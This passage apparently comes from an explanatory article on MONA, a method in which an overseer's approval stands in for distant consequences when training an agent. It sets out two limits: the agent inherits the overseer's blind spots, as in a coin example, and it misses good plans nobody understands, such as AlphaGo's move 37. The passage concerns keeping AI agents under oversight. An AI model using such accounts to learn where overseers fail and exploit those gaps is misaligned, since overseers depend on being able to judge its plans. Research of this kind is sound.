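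Like the learned bonus that kept a tree search away from the edge in Q*Bert, the approval makes a distant consequence count when the agent chooses an action. But Guo and colleagues trained their bonus on what happened in the games, while a MONA overseer has to foresee the consequences. In the coin example, an agent in ordinary training would eventually learn that taking the coin leads to death, because it would die. A MONA agent would keep taking the coin if its overseer did not understand the danger.

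For the same reason, MONA can prevent an agent from learning good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer with the same first impression would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people might not be able to evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered to pose limited danger.
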